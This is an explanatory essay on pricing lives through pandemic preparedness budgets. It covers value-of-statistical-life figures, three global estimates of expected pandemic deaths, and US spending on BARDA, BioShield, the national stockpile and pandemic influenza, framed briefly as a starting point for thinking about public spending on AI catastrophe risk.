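# What pandemic preparedness spending implies about the price of preventing mass deaths, and whether it supports spending more on AI catastrophe risk

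## How a budget can be read as a price per life

Pandemic preparedness is the work governments do before an outbreak to limit deaths from it. They keep stockpiles of drugs and protective equipment, pay for vaccine technology that scientists can adapt to a new pathogen, and run laboratory networks that detect and track disease. Governments spend much of this money in years without a pandemic, so the sums alone give little idea whether they are spending a lot or a little. Dividing the spending by the deaths at stake gives a price per life, which is easier to judge. We can compare the price before COVID-19 with the price since, and compare either with the value that government economists put on preventing a death.

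The price also bears on how much governments should spend to prevent disasters caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much larger public spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if it gives no weight to future generations. An AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by advanced AI that kills a large part of humanity, has never happened, so there is no record of deaths to work from. Pandemics have such a record, and governments already budget for them. If those budgets imply a price per life, a case for AI spending could start from that price.

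Suppose scientists in an invented country estimate a 1 percent chance each year of a severe pandemic that would kill a million people. Expected deaths per year are the deaths in each possible pandemic multiplied by its yearly probability, summed over all sizes. This example has only one size, so the total is 10,000. Real estimates have to add up many sizes and vary widely. If the government spends $2 billion a year against the risk, what price per life has it accepted?

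If the $2 billion prevents all 10,000 deaths, the government pays $200,000 for each life saved, but if it prevents only one death in ten, the price rises to $2 million. Whether $2 million is cheap depends on the dollar value of a saved life, for which US agencies have an official figure.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. In the standard example, each of a million people pays $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Together they pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies, so the VSL is $10 million. This is not a price on the survivor's life, since nobody knows who the survivor is.

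The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a similar example with a larger risk and reaches the same total. In its *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, for a total of $10 million. The agency stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. It once proposed replacing the term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) with "value of mortality risk reduction" because the old name suggests a choice between money and a person's life.

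Much of the evidence for the $10 figure comes from the labor market. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra worker in every 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Together, 10,000 workers in the riskier job earn an extra $10 million a year for one extra expected death, which again gives a VSL of $10 million. Economists make similar inferences from what people pay for smoke alarms, airbags and bicycle helmets. Values inferred from behavior in this way are called revealed willingness to pay, while those obtained by asking people in surveys are called stated preferences. Shulman and Thornley note that US agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European ones on surveys. The EPA's default VSL, for instance, is based on 21 wage studies and five surveys.

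Both methods have flaws. Dangerous jobs are often unpleasant in other ways, so part of the extra pay may have nothing to do with the risk of death (omitted variables). If journals prefer striking results, the published average will also be misleading (publication bias). Ashenfelter and Greenstone raise both problems in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*. However, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, cite five decades of research and a 2025 OECD review of 277 studies from 49 countries, and consider the remaining uncertainty well within what public policy can tolerate. That seems fair when the figure has to be right only to within a factor of two or three, but it wouldn't justify relying on the second digit.

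Current US figures for the value of a statistical life (VSL) are close together. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which is responsible for the national drug stockpile, uses $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). HHS starts from a literature review whose midpoint was $9.0 million in 2013 and adjusts it for inflation and growth in real incomes. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the figure at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Environmental Protection Agency's default of $7.4 million is in 2006 dollars; Shulman and Thornley put its updated equivalent at about $12.2 million for 2021. The HHS method assumes that the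 VSL rises in step with income, so the same reasoning gives a lower figure for a poorer country.

Official practice is less settled than the agreement suggests. According to Hubbell and Krupnick, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone in a January 2026 analysis because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the VSL in February and returned to its earlier method. HHS and the Department of Transportation have kept their guidance. The HHS figure is the natural one to use for real programs in the United States, though $10 million is a convenient round number for invented examples.

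### The three formulas

With a VSL in hand, the invented country's budget needs only three divisions.

Spending per expected death = annual budget ÷ expected deaths per year

Cost per expected life saved = spending per expected death ÷ share averted

Break-even share = spending per expected death ÷ VSL

The share averted is the fraction of expected deaths that the program prevents. In the invented country, spending per expected death is $200,000. If the share averted is 10 percent, the program saves 1,000 expected lives a year at a cost of $2 million each.

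The break-even share is the share averted at which the program's cost equals the value of the lives it saves. We can find it by setting the cost per expected life saved in the second formula equal to the VSL and solving for the share. At a VSL of $10 million, the break-even share is 2 percent, or 200 lives a year, because 200 lives at $10 million each are worth $2 billion. At the HHS central figure, it is 1.4 percent. Across the full HHS range, from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, it only varies from 3 percent to 0.9 percent.

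This third formula is useful because the share of deaths averted is usually the number people know least about. Someone can judge whether a stockpile would prevent at least 2 percent of deaths without knowing whether it would prevent 5 percent or 30 percent. US regulators have used the same method. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* looked at more than 20 rules from 2007 to 2009 and found that agencies sometimes used the VSL to calculate how large a rule's health benefits had to be to cover its cost.

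An error in any input changes the price by the same factor. If the true chance of a pandemic is one in a thousand per year instead of one in a hundred, expected deaths fall to 1,000, spending per expected death rises to $2 million, and the break-even share rises from 2 percent to 20 percent. The program is then no longer an obvious bargain and needs a stronger justification. The budget and the deaths must also cover the same population. Dividing one country's budget by the whole world's deaths gives a very low figure that reflects the country's generosity more than its prudence.

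The formulas also assign a program's entire cost to preventing deaths, although pandemics do other damage. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion in total, including lost output and lasting illness. If the invented program also saves the economy an expected $1 billion a year, its net cost is $1 billion and each life costs $1 million, half the earlier figure. A price per life that ignores such savings therefore overstates the cost of saving the lives alone.

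### Average and marginal cost

The $2 million is an average over the whole budget. It does not follow that another $2 million would save another life. Governments with any sense buy the most effective measures first, and later money then buys less. Suppose the invented budget grew in slices of $500 million:

| Annual budget | Lives saved per year by the last $500 million | Cost per life in that slice | Average cost per life |
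|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 600 | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| $1.0 billion | 250 | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| $1.5 billion | 100 | $5 million | $1.6 million |
| $2.0 billion | 50 | $10 million | $2.0 million |
| $2.5 billion | 20 | $25 million | $2.5 million |

Whether the budget should grow depends on the marginal cost, which is the cost of saving the next life. At $2 billion, the last portion of spending costs exactly $10 million per life, equal to a $10 million VSL. Another half billion would cost $25 million per life, more than any value in the HHS range. The average cost is only $2 million per life, which could make the program look underfunded.

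Additional spending can also save more lives per dollar than the average. A disease-detection network may save almost nobody until it covers enough cities to catch an outbreak early, so the money that completes it does far more good than earlier spending. Published budgets give average costs, and estimating the marginal cost requires separate evidence about what an additional program would do.

Timing also matters, because governments discount future costs and benefits, dividing them by one plus the discount rate for each year of delay. In an example from *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a guide from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, a $200 million cost that starts a year later counts as $187 million at a 7 percent rate. The effect is much larger over a decade. Shulman and Thornley value the same reduction in catastrophic risk at $1.27 trillion if it came immediately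 and $646 billion if it came after ten years.

The discount rate doesn't affect the price per life when each year's spending buys protection for that same year. It does matter for vaccine research that may pay off in the 2030s, and when agencies value years of life instead of lives. Kearsley divides the $14.1 million value of a statistical life (VSL) by the 23.1 discounted years that a 40-year-old has left, at a 3 percent rate, and gets $611,000 per year. At that value, preventing the death of someone with ten discounted years left is worth about $6.1 million, so a pandemic that mostly kills older people has a higher break-even share than it would if every death were valued at the full VSL.

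### Accepted and refused offers

So far the VSL has served as an outside standard for the budget. The budget can also be used to infer the value that the government itself places on a life, but it gives only a lower bound. If the invented legislature votes the whole $2 billion believing that it will save 1,000 lives a year, it has accepted a price of $2 million per life, so it must value a life at $2 million or more. It might have been willing to pay five times as much.

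A refusal gives an upper bound. If the legislature then turns down a further $500 million that would save 20 lives, it has declined to pay $25 million per life, so it values a life at less than that. The two votes place the value between $2 million and $25 million. Separate votes on each slice would narrow this range, because accepting the fourth slice would raise the lower bound to $10 million. The HHS figure of $14.1 million would fall within the narrower range.

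Spending per expected death is a lower bound on the cost per life saved, because no program can prevent more than all of the expected deaths. A government that knowingly spends $200,000 per expected death has therefore accepted a price of at least $200,000 per life, however well the program works.

The best-known real case of this kind of inference comes from American highways. In 1987 the federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Keeping the lower limit would have saved lives but made trips longer. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* examines 21 states that raised the limit and estimates that drivers there saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. The states accepted the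 additional deaths in exchange for the time saved, so $1.54 million is an upper bound on the value they placed on a life. The sampling error may be around a third of the estimate.

That is roughly $3 million in today's money, less than half of the lowest HHS figure. Public choices can imply a much lower value than agencies use in their analyses. The bound depends on the dollar value assigned to an hour of driving. Kearsley values unpaid time at the after-tax wage, which would make the states' bound even lower. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also built a model to estimate the value itself from differences between states that did and did not raise the limit. Most of its estimates were below $1.54 million, but they were too imprecise to add much to the bound.

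A price per life inferred from a budget should use the number of lives that decision-makers expected to save. A legislature that spent $2 billion expecting to save 1,000 lives accepted a price of $2 million per life, not $20 million, even if it saved only 100. The inference also requires that decision-makers had a real choice, as each state did when its speed-limit decision involved a definite trade between hours and deaths. A preparedness budget may be small because lawmakers rejected a larger one or because no one proposed one. Only a rejection sets an upper bound on what lawmakers would pay per life, and their votes may be a poor guide to what the public would pay.

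## How many deaths a year pandemics are expected to cause

Calculating a price per life requires an estimate of how many people pandemics are expected to kill. Published estimates range from about 240,000 to 2.5 million deaths a year worldwide, which imply roughly 10,000 to 71,000 in the United States. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how often very large pandemics happen, which is hard to estimate from history because there have been so few.

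The average number of pandemic deaths a year depends heavily on whether the count includes the 1918 influenza. The technical annex to *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, scales the past century's influenza pandemics to the population of 2020. The 1918 influenza killed 20 million to 100 million people, equivalent to 87 million to 433 million in 2020. The pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 together add 4 million to 7 million. For COVID-19, *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, gives 27 million excess deaths by December 2023, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. These pandemics average 1.1 million to 4.4 million deaths a year from 1918 to 2023. If the count starts in 1921, the average is about 300,000, almost three-quarters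 lower even on the lowest figure for 1918.

### From arrival rates to a yearly toll

Researchers get around this by estimating the frequency of epidemics separately from their size. Epidemics of some size are common enough to count over a few decades. Estimating how large they become requires a much longer record, or a simulation, because only a few epidemics in a hundred kill millions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new pandemic starts in one year out of ten on average (the arrival rate). Of these pandemics, 80 percent kill 10,000 people, 18 percent kill a million and 2 percent kill 50 million (the distribution of severity). Multiplying the arrival rate by each share gives the yearly probability of a pandemic of that size. Multiplying that probability by the number of deaths gives the contribution of pandemics of that size to the expected yearly toll.

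| Deaths in the pandemic | Share of pandemics | Yearly probability | Yearly chance of one at least this large | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80% | 8% | 10% | 800 |
| 1 million | 18% | 1.8% | 2% | 18,000 |
| 50 million | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100,000 |
| All sizes | 100% | 10% | | 118,800 |

The fourth column is an exceedance curve. For each size, it gives the chance that a pandemic at least that deadly starts in a given year. Insurers use such curves for floods and earthquakes, and they have a convenient property: the area under the curve equals the expected toll. In the invented world, the first 10,000 deaths have a 10 percent chance of happening, the next 990,000 have a 2 percent chance and the next 49 million have a 0.2 percent chance. Multiplying and adding gives 118,800 again. When pandemics can be any size, the sum becomes an integral:

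Expected deaths per year = ∫ P(a pandemic kills at least s people) ds

The integral runs from zero to the largest possible death toll. In the example, the pandemic that kills 50 million people accounts for 84 percent of the expected deaths, although it happens on average only once every 500 years. In real estimates, too, rare and very deadly pandemics account for most of the expected deaths.

### Three estimates

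*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) estimates an expected toll of 720,000 deaths a year from pandemic influenza, the only disease it covers. About 95 percent of these deaths come from severe pandemics, which account for 0.93 expected deaths per 10,000 people a year, compared with 0.05 for moderate ones. Fan and colleagues used the historical record since the 1700s, which includes six pandemics that each killed between 0.03 and 0.08 percent of the world's population, and the far worse one of 1918. For severe pandemics, they relied on models built for insurers. In one of these models, the yearly chance of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 was 0.5 to 1 percent. Earlier modelers had calculated that such a pandemic would have killed 21 million to 33 million people in 2015, far fewer than if it had killed the same share of the population as in 1918, and Fan and colleagues got similar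 values.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, included epidemics of every kind. They built on work by Marani and colleagues, who documented 476 significant epidemics since 1600 and had figures for deaths and duration for 271 of them. Marani's team measured severity in deaths per thousand people per year and found that the mix of small and large epidemics had stayed much the same for four centuries. It closely follows a generalized Pareto distribution, a formula suited to quantities where a few cases dwarf all the others. For the arrival rate they used only the latest 20 years of their data, seven of which had a detectable epidemic. The chance in any year of an epidemic with a severity of at least i is then:

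P(at least i) = 0.35 × 0.38 × [1 + 1.41 × (i − 0.001) ÷ 0.0113]^(−1/1.41)

The 0.35 is seven years out of 20. The 0.38 is the fitted chance that an epidemic is large enough to leave a record, with the threshold at 0.001 deaths per thousand people. The other numbers determine how quickly the probability falls as severity rises.

Glennerster and colleagues' estimates imply that pandemics will cause about 240,000 deaths a year on average. They report mortality losses of $519 billion a year, using a worldwide value of a statistical life (VSL) of $1.3 million. The $519 billion is a constant yearly sum equivalent to losses that grow over time, because they assume that the VSL rises with incomes at 1.6 percent a year. With their 4 percent discount rate, the constant sum is 1.67 times the first-year loss (0.04 ÷ (0.04 − 0.016)). The first-year loss is therefore about $311 billion, which gives the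 240,000 deaths when divided by $1.3 million. Dividing the full $519 billion by $1.3 million would give 400,000 deaths, which is too many because the $519 billion includes the later growth in the VSL. They hold the population fixed, so the expected number of deaths is the same every year.

Madhav and colleagues simulated outbreaks instead of fitting a curve to past ones. Each simulation begins when an animal virus infects one person, and it tracks the disease day by day as it spreads through commuting and air travel, until transmission stops. For each run, they drew the virus's transmissibility, its fatality rate and the delay before a vaccine arrives from ranges based on past outbreaks and, where data were scarce, on expert judgment. The arrival rates in their technical annex imply one influenza pandemic about every 30 years and one outbreak of a SARS-like coronavirus about every nine years.

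The team simulated 100,000 versions of "next year" and found an average of 2.5 million deaths. Influenza accounts for 1.6 million of these, coronaviruses for 890,000, and Ebola and other viral hemorrhagic fevers for 26,000. The total was the same in the version the Center for Global Development issued in 2023 and in the book chapter published in 2025. The simulations include vaccination and distancing, so these deaths would happen despite the response, and there would be more with no preparedness at all.

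### Why the estimates differ

The range of diseases covered explains little of the difference between the estimates. Glennerster and colleagues cover the most diseases but expect the fewest deaths, a third of what Fan and colleagues expect from influenza alone. Even for influenza, Madhav and colleagues expect more than twice as many deaths as Fan and colleagues do. Madhav and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because it leaves out bacterial diseases, mosquito-borne diseases, wholly unknown pathogens and any deliberate or accidental release.

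The choice of years used to estimate the arrival rate matters more. Epidemics were unusually rare in the 20 years that Glennerster and colleagues used. They argue that longer records give too little weight to medical progress, and cite this as one reason their estimate is lower than that of Fan and colleagues. The argument is strong for plague and other bacterial diseases, which antibiotics have largely brought under control. It is weaker for influenza, where, as they acknowledge in their later chapter on vaccines, no medical breakthrough has reduced the risk as sharply.

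The 20-year window also ends before COVID-19. Adding COVID-19 as one more epidemic year would raise the arrival rate, and the expected toll, by only a seventh, because the arrival rate depends on how many years had epidemics, not on how many people died in them.

Madhav and colleagues think pandemic risk is rising as people travel more and come into closer contact with wildlife, but their main figures assume that it stays constant. On that assumption, a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people has a 4.2 percent chance of starting in any year and a 66 percent chance over 25 years. In their sensitivity test, the 25-year chance is 88 percent if the risk grows by 5 percent a year and 57 percent if it shrinks by 2 percent a year.

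The teams disagree about how many people a once-in-a-century pandemic, meaning one with a 1 percent chance each year, would kill. Glennerster and colleagues expect about 7.5 million deaths over three years, while Madhav and colleagues expect 68 million. Fan and colleagues expect 21 million to 33 million deaths from a pandemic that recurs every 100 to 200 years. The highest of these figures is about nine times the lowest, which is close to the tenfold difference in the yearly tolls.

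None of the three estimates is clearly right. Glennerster and colleagues use a method simple enough for anyone to check, but they assume that the pattern of pandemic severity since 1600, when plague and smallpox were major killers, still holds for the viruses that threaten people now. Madhav and colleagues model those viruses directly, but their results depend heavily on how quickly governments respond, and there is little evidence about that. Outsiders also cannot rerun their whole model, because part of the code and data is proprietary. Fan and colleagues' figures for the rarest and most severe pandemics come largely from insurance models of the same general type as Madhav and colleagues' model.

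### The tail problem

In the curve from Marani's team, a large epidemic ten times deadlier than another is only about five times rarer, so each tenfold band of severity contributes about twice as many expected deaths as the band below. If severity had no upper limit, these contributions would keep growing and expected deaths would be infinite. Severity cannot exceed 1,000 deaths per thousand people, which is human extinction, but nobody knows whether a curve fitted to past epidemics holds anywhere near that point.

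Glennerster and colleagues therefore cap the curve at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year. They took the highest credible death toll for the 1918 influenza, 100 million, spread it over three years and divided it by the population of the time. At today's population, that rate would kill about 140 million people in a single year. They count any worse pandemic as if it killed at the capped rate. By their formula, the chance of a pandemic reaching the cap is roughly 1 in 1,800 a year, and such pandemics still account for about a third of the 240,000 deaths expected a year.

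They also tested other caps. The last column converts their dollar losses into deaths in the same way as before.

| Cap, in deaths per thousand people per year | Yearly mortality loss | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9 (halved) | $339 billion | 156,000 |
| 17.8 (baseline) | $519 billion | 240,000 |
| 35.6 (doubled) | $640 billion | 295,000 |
| None short of extinction | $1,283 billion | 592,000 |

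Halving or doubling the cap changes the toll by at most about a third. Removing it more than doubles the toll, and all the extra deaths come from pandemics worse than any in the data. Even without the cap, the total is less than a quarter of Madhav and colleagues' 2.5 million, so the cap cannot be the main reason for the difference.

Fan and colleagues also used a fat-tailed curve, but in theirs a pandemic ten times deadlier is about 20 times rarer. Each band therefore adds fewer expected deaths than the one below it, so the total stays finite without a cap.

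Madhav and colleagues have no need of one either, since a simulated virus eventually runs out of people to infect. Their once-in-a-thousand-years pandemic kills 220 million people, only about three times as many as their once-in-a-century one. Most of their expected deaths come from pandemics that kill between 8 million and 200 million:

| Deaths in the simulated outbreak | Share of outbreaks | Share of expected deaths |
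|---|---|---|
| Under 8 million | about 95% | 3% |
| 8–50 million | 3.1% | 29% |
| 50–100 million | 0.8% | 23% |
| 100–200 million | 0.48% | 27% |
| Over 200 million | 0.14% | 18% |

About half of the simulated outbreaks kill an average of only around 120 people. The 1.4 percent of outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people account for 68 percent of the deaths. Preparing only for the most common kind of outbreak would therefore address almost none of the expected deaths.

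The authors acknowledge that little is known about the largest pandemics. Governments might respond with far stricter quarantines than any in the model, or society might collapse and many more people might die. They give no margin of error for the 2.5 million estimate because the one they could calculate covers only chance variation between simulated years and would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

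### COVID-19 as a check

COVID-19 was large enough to test these estimates against, but the test depends on which deaths are counted. Madhav and colleagues cite a World Health Organization (WHO) analysis that found 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, 2.7 times the 5.42 million that countries reported. The ratio was about 10 in India and 1.1 in the United States. The excess death count includes people who died because hospitals were full and subtracts deaths that lockdowns prevented, such as traffic deaths. Madhav and colleagues estimate that the infection itself killed 11 million to 12 million people in those two years.

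The later total of 27 million excess deaths equals 11 years of the deaths that Madhav and colleagues expect, 37 years of those Fan and colleagues expect, and about 110 years of those Glennerster and colleagues expect. One pandemic can't show which estimate is right, since even a very rare event can happen at any time. But if a pandemic like COVID-19 came once a century, and there were no others, the average would be 270,000 deaths a year, above the lowest estimate of 240,000.

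Glennerster and colleagues give a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 a yearly chance of about 1 in 105. But the severity they entered for COVID-19 corresponds to about 7.5 million deaths over three years, while the same row of their data lists 21.3 million. At 21.3 million, their formula gives a yearly chance of only about 1 in 215. Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance at 2 to 3 percent, or once in 33 to 50 years. Their test is fairer because they compared the 6.5 million deaths reported by the end of 2022 with simulated deaths that they had adjusted for the same kind of underreporting.

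The next pandemic may kill younger people than COVID-19 did. COVID-19 mostly killed older people, whose deaths count for less when agencies value years of life. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, people over 80 face the highest risk, but they are relatively few, and about two-thirds of the expected deaths are among people under 60. Valuing each death at the full VSL is therefore more reasonable for the simulated deaths than for a repeat of COVID-19.

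### The expected toll in the United States

Judging a US budget requires an estimate of American deaths. The simplest approach is to assign the United States about 4.2 percent of global deaths, which is its share of the world's population. Two of the three teams also published regional figures, and in both cases the US toll is lower than that.

| Estimate | World | US by population share | US from regional figures |
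|---|---|---|---|
| Glennerster and colleagues | 240,000 | 10,000 | None published |
| Fan and colleagues | 720,000 | 30,000 | about 7,500 |
| Madhav and colleagues | 2.5 million | 105,000 | 71,000 |

Madhav and colleagues estimate the US figure directly. Fan and colleagues give only a total of 28,000 for all high-income countries. The United States has a little over a quarter of the people in those countries, and the 7,500 is its share of the deaths if they are proportional to population.

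Rich countries should have lower death rates in pandemics because they have more hospital beds and oxygen, detect outbreaks sooner and get vaccines first, but their older populations partly offset this advantage. Madhav and colleagues expect 2.2 deaths a year per 10,000 Americans, compared with 3.2 for the world. If every region had the same mix of ages, the gap would be wider, with 1.7 deaths for the United States and 3.0 for the world.

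COVID-19 gives reason to doubt that wealth greatly reduces a country's pandemic death rate. In the WHO analysis, the United States had 28 excess deaths per 10,000 people in 2020 and 2021, compared with 19 worldwide. That is roughly 930,000 American deaths, about 50% more than the country's share of the world's population would predict. This is hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' regional figures, which imply that people in high-income countries face only about a quarter of the average risk. Madhav and colleagues' discount for wealth of about a third is easier to defend, though a virus that mostly killed old people would eliminate it.

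A sensible range for the United States is therefore 10,000 to 71,000 expected deaths a year. The low end is the US share, by population, of the smallest world estimate, with no reduction for US wealth. The high end is Madhav and colleagues' direct figure. We use 30,000 as a middle value because it matches the US population share of Fan and colleagues' estimate and is close to the geometric mean of the two ends, but there is no reason to think it more likely than 20,000 or 40,000. For any given budget, spending per expected death is about seven times higher at the low end of the range than at the high end.

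## What the United States spent on preparedness before 2020 and since

The United States spends slightly more on preparing for pandemics than it did before COVID-19. Four federal budget lines pay for most of the government's late-stage work on vaccines, drugs and stockpiles. Congress appropriated about $2.2 billion for them in 2019 and $3.2 billion in 2026. More than half of the increase offset inflation, and the total was about 0.01% of GDP in both years.

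All budget years are US fiscal years, which run from October to September, so 2019 was the last full budget year before the pandemic. A base budget is the regular funding that Congress approves every year. An emergency supplement is one-off funding that Congress approves after a crisis begins. Presidents also send Congress a budget request each year, which Congress can ignore. Mistaking a request for a budget can lead to very large errors. For example, President Biden requested $88.2 billion for pandemic preparedness in 2022, but Congress never approved the money.

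### What counts as preparedness

The widest count comes from researchers at Johns Hopkins University, whose series on federal health security spending starts in 2010. For 2018 they found nearly 200 programs with a combined budget of $14.24 billion. The programs cover defenses against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, general disaster preparedness, and work on pandemic influenza and other emerging diseases. Much of this, such as radiation detection, would do nothing against a pandemic. The four lines made up only about a seventh of the total.

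The four lines pay for medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment that governments hold or develop for health emergencies. All four now belong to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of HHS. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) describes how a product moves from one agency to the next. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for early research. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) takes over promising products and pays for late trials and manufacturing. Project BioShield, a fund Congress created in 2004, then guarantees purchases of products against biological, chemical and nuclear threats. These products often have no other buyer. The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of countermeasures, stores the products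 and replaces them when they expire. A separate pandemic influenza line pays for vaccine production capacity, research and a store of vaccine ingredients.

Buying a product for the stockpile commits later budgets to replacing it. For example, BARDA is paying for a freeze-dried version of the smallpox vaccine JYNNEOS that keeps longer, and ASPR expects the stockpile to take over the cost of replacing it, $120 million a year, in 2027. Twelve other products have already moved to the stockpile's budget or are due to. ASPR estimates that replacing all 13 will cost $947 million in 2029, up from $126 million in 2025. That would use up nearly all of the stockpile's current budget of $1 billion. These products treat or prevent anthrax, botulism, smallpox, Ebola and radiation injuries, so a stockpile with a flat budget would have little left for a respiratory pandemic.

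### Money after each scare

Before COVID-19, most of the new money for pandemics came in emergency supplements. The largest early one followed the spread of H5N1 bird flu in Asia. President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion in November 2005, and Congress approved $3.8 billion that December and another $2.3 billion the following June. The government spent most of it on vaccine production and antiviral drugs, and about $600 million went to state and local governments. In 2025 prices, the two supplements total nearly $10 billion, enough to fund the pandemic influenza budget line at its current level for more than 30 years.

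Later supplemental funding came after an outbreak had begun. Congress approved $7.65 billion in 2009 for H1N1 influenza, $5.4 billion in 2014 for Ebola and $1.1 billion in 2016 for Zika. The Zika money came more than seven months after President Obama asked for $1.9 billion.

Meanwhile, the grants that help states prepare were shrinking. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives state and local health departments money for the staff, laboratories and planning they need in an emergency, including for distributing vaccines and drugs. These grants grew quickly after the anthrax letters of 2001, to about $940 million in 2002. By 2019 they had fallen to $675 million, a drop of about half after inflation. Separate federal grants for hospital preparedness fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $265 million in 2019.

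Supplemental funding can be much larger than the base budget. In March 2020 Congress passed a law making up to $16 billion available for the stockpile, more than 22 times that year's base budget of $705 million. The government had to spend it while other countries were seeking the same masks and ventilators. Supplemental funding also paid for COVID-19 vaccine purchases. None of this money paid for preparation in advance, so it doesn't belong in the base budget.

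Supplements also make ordinary budgets hard to read for years afterward. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026), CDC committed more than $12.5 billion in grants in 2023, of which over $5.8 billion was for COVID-19. The total was therefore nearly double CDC's normal level.

### The base budget since 2019

The table below shows what Congress enacted for the four lines and what President Trump requested for 2027. The later figures come from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* and its 2026 operating plan. The 2027 column includes staff costs that the request would move to a new budget line, because the earlier columns include them.

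| Millions of dollars | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 562 | 950 | 1,015 | 1,050 | 760 |
| Project BioShield | 735 | 820 | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 610 | 965 | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pandemic influenza | 260 | 328 | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Total | 2,167 | 3,063 | 3,128 | 3,208 | 2,793 |
| Total in 2025 prices | 2,730 | 3,250 | 3,130 | 3,110 | 2,630 |
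| Dollars per $10,000 of GDP | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Consumer prices rose about 26 percent from 2019 to 2025, including a rise of about 6 percent from 2023 to 2025. The table's figures for 2026 and 2027 use assumed annual rates of 3 percent for inflation and 5 percent for growth in the dollar value of GDP.

On these figures, the base budget rose by about 14 percent in real terms between 2019 and 2026. The exact inflation rate for 2026 hardly matters, since prices would have to be 48 percent above their 2019 level to cancel the increase. All of the growth came by 2023, and the budget has since fallen by about 4 percent in real terms. The 2027 request would take it slightly below its 2019 level in real terms, unless inflation over the two years averages only about 1 percent.

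The four lines also fared very differently:

| | 2019, in 2025 prices | 2026, in 2025 prices | Real change | Cents per $10,000 of GDP, 2019 | Cents per $10,000 of GDP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $710 million | $1,020 million | +44% | 26 | 33 |
| Project BioShield | $930 million | $830 million | −11% | 35 | 27 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $770 million | $970 million | +26% | 29 | 31 |
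| Pandemic influenza | $330 million | $300 million | −9% | 12 | 10 |

The influenza line is the only one of the four that pays solely for pandemic preparedness, and it buys less than it did before COVID-19. Influenza causes almost two-thirds of expected pandemic deaths in Madhav and colleagues' simulations. The line fell by $20 million in 2025, but ASPR made up the difference that year with unspent influenza money. The line received no such addition in 2026.

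ASPR reports that the influenza money pays for the capacity of American factories to make 660 million doses of antigen, the active ingredient of a flu vaccine, within six months of receiving the right virus strain. It also pays for a government stockpile of adjuvant, which strengthens the immune response to a vaccine. The government had 162 million doses in 2025 and aims to have 100 million in 2027.

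### How much of the money is for pandemics

BARDA and Project BioShield mainly prepare for 17 threats that the Department of Homeland Security considers dangerous to the nation. These include nerve agents, radiation, anthrax and botulism, none of which can cause a pandemic. BARDA says its current funding doesn't allow it to buy countermeasures specifically for emerging infectious diseases. It works on these diseases only where they overlap with one of the 17 threats or influenza, or where a technology would be useful against many diseases.

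Preparations for one threat can help against another. Health officials used smallpox vaccines and antivirals from Project BioShield against mpox, and BARDA's work on Ebola helped it develop experimental vaccines for two related viruses. But a budget that also covers burn dressings and nerve-agent antidotes should not count in full as pandemic spending.

Some pandemic spending also lies outside the four lines. According to ASPR, Congress appropriated $6.7 billion for medical countermeasures at HHS in 2025. The four lines account for $3.1 billion of this, and NIH research for almost $2.9 billion. The rest goes to CDC and to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new products. Adding the state and hospital preparedness programs brings the total to about $7.7 billion.

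| What is counted | Base budget, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza line only | $0.3 billion |
| The four ASPR lines | $3.1 billion |
| All HHS countermeasure work | $6.7 billion |
| The same, with state and hospital preparedness | about $7.7 billion |

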